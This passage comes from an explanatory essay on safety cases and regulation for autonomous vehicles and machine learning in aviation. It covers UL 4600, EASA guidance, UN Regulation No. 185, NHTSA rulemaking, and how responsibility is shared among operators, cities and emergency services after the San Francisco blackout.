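| 6. A stuck taxi moves before it causes harm | No | Staff numbers, mobile coverage and fire-engine routes |
| 7. The other claims stay true | No | Records of updates, roadworks and incidents |

The third claim does not follow from the second, because a detector can repeatedly miss the same people. Suppose people step out in front of the taxis 200,000 times a year. If the 1% that the detector misses are people it never detects, the cars will fail to notice someone 2,000 times a year.

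The car's integrator can supply evidence for the third and fourth claims. The sixth also needs evidence from a mobile network operator and a fire service, which may have no contract with the taxi company. An assessor who is 99% sure of each of the seven claims, but does not know how errors in them are related, can justify only 93% confidence that all seven are true. UL 4600 does not set how safe is safe enough, so somebody still has to decide that.

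A good safety case lets people notice when a claim stops being true. Developers using UL 4600 attach measurements to claims, such as the share of stuck taxis that get an answer within 30 seconds. A bad result means the argument needs repair, even if nobody has been hurt. In a blackout like San Francisco's, such a measurement could show within minutes that the sixth claim was failing.

But a safety case can also be written just to support a conclusion that everybody already believes. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing 14 people. The official inquiry, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case should have caught the danger of fuel near a hot air duct. Three organisations had helped prepare or check the safety case, and many people assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. Requiring a safety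 case therefore helps only if somebody independent tries to find what is wrong with it.

### What learned components add

Engineers often draw development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming back up the other. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, adds a second V for preparing data, training a model and checking what it has learned, forming a W. Christensen and colleagues explain that applicants must show that a model is stable across all the conditions it is meant to work in, including rare ones, and establish a limit on how much worse it could perform on new data. Statistical tests alone do not meet EASA's objectives.

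These requirements strengthen the evidence for claims about the component, such as the first two in the table. The later claims still need evidence about the rest of the system. Christensen and colleagues cite work showing that ordinary development processes can accommodate some learned components up to level C, including a runway-sign classifier. They say standard methods are not enough at levels A and B.

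Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, have worked on a joint standard for machine learning in aviation since 2019. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as its target publication date, but in August Christensen and colleagues still called the standard forthcoming. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists supporting information for mid-2027, along with a study of gaps concerning reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Manufacturers can use the drafts to prepare, but aviation does not yet seem to have a finished standard for machine learning.

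### The new rules for automated cars

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules approved two texts on automated driving. One is a global technical regulation, which countries such as the United States and China would have to turn into national rules. The other, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, including Japan, Britain and the members of the European Union.

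Regulation No. 185 cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) formally notified countries that they had six months to object, and the regulation will be adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News had expected the rules to take effect about a month after the article was published.

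Under the new rules, the cars must drive at least as well as a competent human. A manufacturer also needs an audited safety management system and a safety case, and must monitor its cars after they go into service. The rules rely more on these three requirements than on strict tests with pass marks, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. The manufacturer therefore has to argue that the car is safe as a whole.

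The rules are less complete for systems outside the car. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the drafters list remote assistance and connectivity among the subjects the first versions do not address. In October, Britain suggested considering requirements for cars that do not receive expected remote support, as happened in San Francisco. It also found that Regulation No. 185 has no specific provision for assessing some of its requirements. A guidance document may follow in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

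Another British paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, considers approving a driving system separately from the vehicle, as authorities do with aircraft engines. A supplier could then avoid repeating the same assessment for every car model. But the paper warns that the requirements are hard to split, that suppliers might withhold information, and that legal responsibility could be unclear. It suggests that the supplier and car maker share the requirements for managing safety and still validate the system in the vehicle, which could catch a problem like the height of the van's camera.

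US rules may rely more on tests. The law requires federal vehicle standards to be objective, and NHTSA plans to define "behavioral competencies" for automated cars, with a test for each. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants manufacturers to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle passes, as he says in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). NHTSA hopes to finish the rule before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. It would first ask the public how to assess the cars, according to the abstract published by the White House budget office, OMB.

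NHTSA is removing requirements that assume a human driver. *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), by the law firm Covington, describes a proposal to drop the requirement for hand or foot brake controls in cars that no human will ever drive. The cars would still have to stop within the same distance. NHTSA treats whether a car brakes at the right moment as "an independent question". Federal standards therefore cover the brakes, but the rule on deciding when to use them is still years away.

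In June, NHTSA also withdrew AV STEP, a voluntary programme proposed under the previous administration. It is now collecting comments until July 2027 on new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and emergency crews.

Tests are easier to enforce than a safety case because a company and a regulator can repeat them and get the same result. But a test of one car at a dark junction would not reveal that 1,000 cars can overwhelm ten remote assistants with requests for help. A safety case can cover that risk, but only if the company thinks of it or an assessor asks about it. Regulators could use both, with tests for known situations and a safety case for how the components work together.

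### When nobody owns the hazard

Approving each vehicle still leaves hazards that no single organisation controls. During the blackout in San Francisco, Waymo controlled its cars and remote staff, the utility controlled the power supply, and the city was responsible for the traffic lights and fire engines. Preventing a Waymo car from blocking a fire engine could depend on all three.

Under proposed guidance for the UN rules, a company could pass part of such a hazard to somebody else. A car must have a way to respond to instructions from police and similar officials. A British proposal would allow the manufacturer to meet this requirement by letting the official drive the car. Morrison objects to relying on emergency crews for this, because they do not bring extra people to move cars. The crews would take on a job that the manufacturer's safety case depends on, perhaps without having agreed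 to it.

One option is to make a single integrator responsible for everything, as aviation does for an aircraft. The integrator could add up the errors that each part allows and reject any part that does not fit. This works well inside one company. Waymo controls both its software and its remote assistance, so it can reasonably be asked to show that the remote staff can cope when many cars need help at once. But it works badly across a city, because the integrator would need power over rival taxi companies and the fire service, and few of them would accept that.

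An authority for the shared space could instead be responsible for showing that the combination is safe. It can change the space, for instance by moving a helicopter route or setting aside parking for stranded taxis, and it can set limits for all operators together. But the FAA already had this role in Washington when the collision happened. An authority that designs the routes, runs the tower and oversees safety is judging its own work, so someone outside it needs to check that work.

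Authority over autonomous vehicles on American roads is divided among federal regulators, who set standards for vehicles, states, which license drivers and robotaxi services, and cities, which manage most of the streets. California's cities have to deal with stopped robotaxis but do not issue their permits. A bill that a House committee approved in May would let a federal agency override some state rules for automated trucks. Common rules would help companies that operate across state lines, but could leave local officials with less power over hazards they see first.

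Shared incident data would help whoever is in charge. The company's records show how long a taxi waited for an answer and the fire service's show how long its engine was delayed, so both are needed to see the whole event. Reporting already helps with crashes. Covington says NHTSA began investigating Avride, which runs automated cars in Texas, after reviewing its incident reports and video of several incidents. NHTSA wants to keep a streamlined version of its reporting requirement for another three years. But a taxi that delays a fire engine without hitting anything might never appear in crash reports.

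Measurements taken before a crash could fill part of this gap. In European Commission tests on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, ranking by distance to the vehicle ahead would rate a random crash as riskier than a random sample of normal driving about 88% of the time. This helps identify dangerous following, but it could miss a taxi parked across a fire station's exit with plenty of space ahead of it. Having data also doesn't oblige anyone to act. The FAA had years of records of close passes near Washington's airport before the collision.

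The remaining option is for organisations to agree on an interface, meaning what each will do for the others and under what conditions. Each side can then test its own part, as makers of compatible collision-avoidance systems do. California's AB 1777, whose main provisions took effect in July 2026, is a simple example. When an emergency official tells a robotaxi company to clear an area, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. However, a company could meet this deadline while its cars sat waiting for remote staff.

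A stronger agreement would require the cars to start moving within two minutes. If 100 of them could get stuck at once and each needed 20 seconds of a person's time, the company would need

100 × 20 / 120 ≈ 17 staff

ready to answer. The city could test this with a drill. But only the fire service knows how long its engines can wait, and the company is best placed to estimate how many cars might stop together, so neither could write the agreement alone. It would also cover only the emergencies they had thought of, and pedestrians and other drivers would not be parties to it. Somebody would still need the authority to enforce it and to change it when an incident showed that it had left something out.
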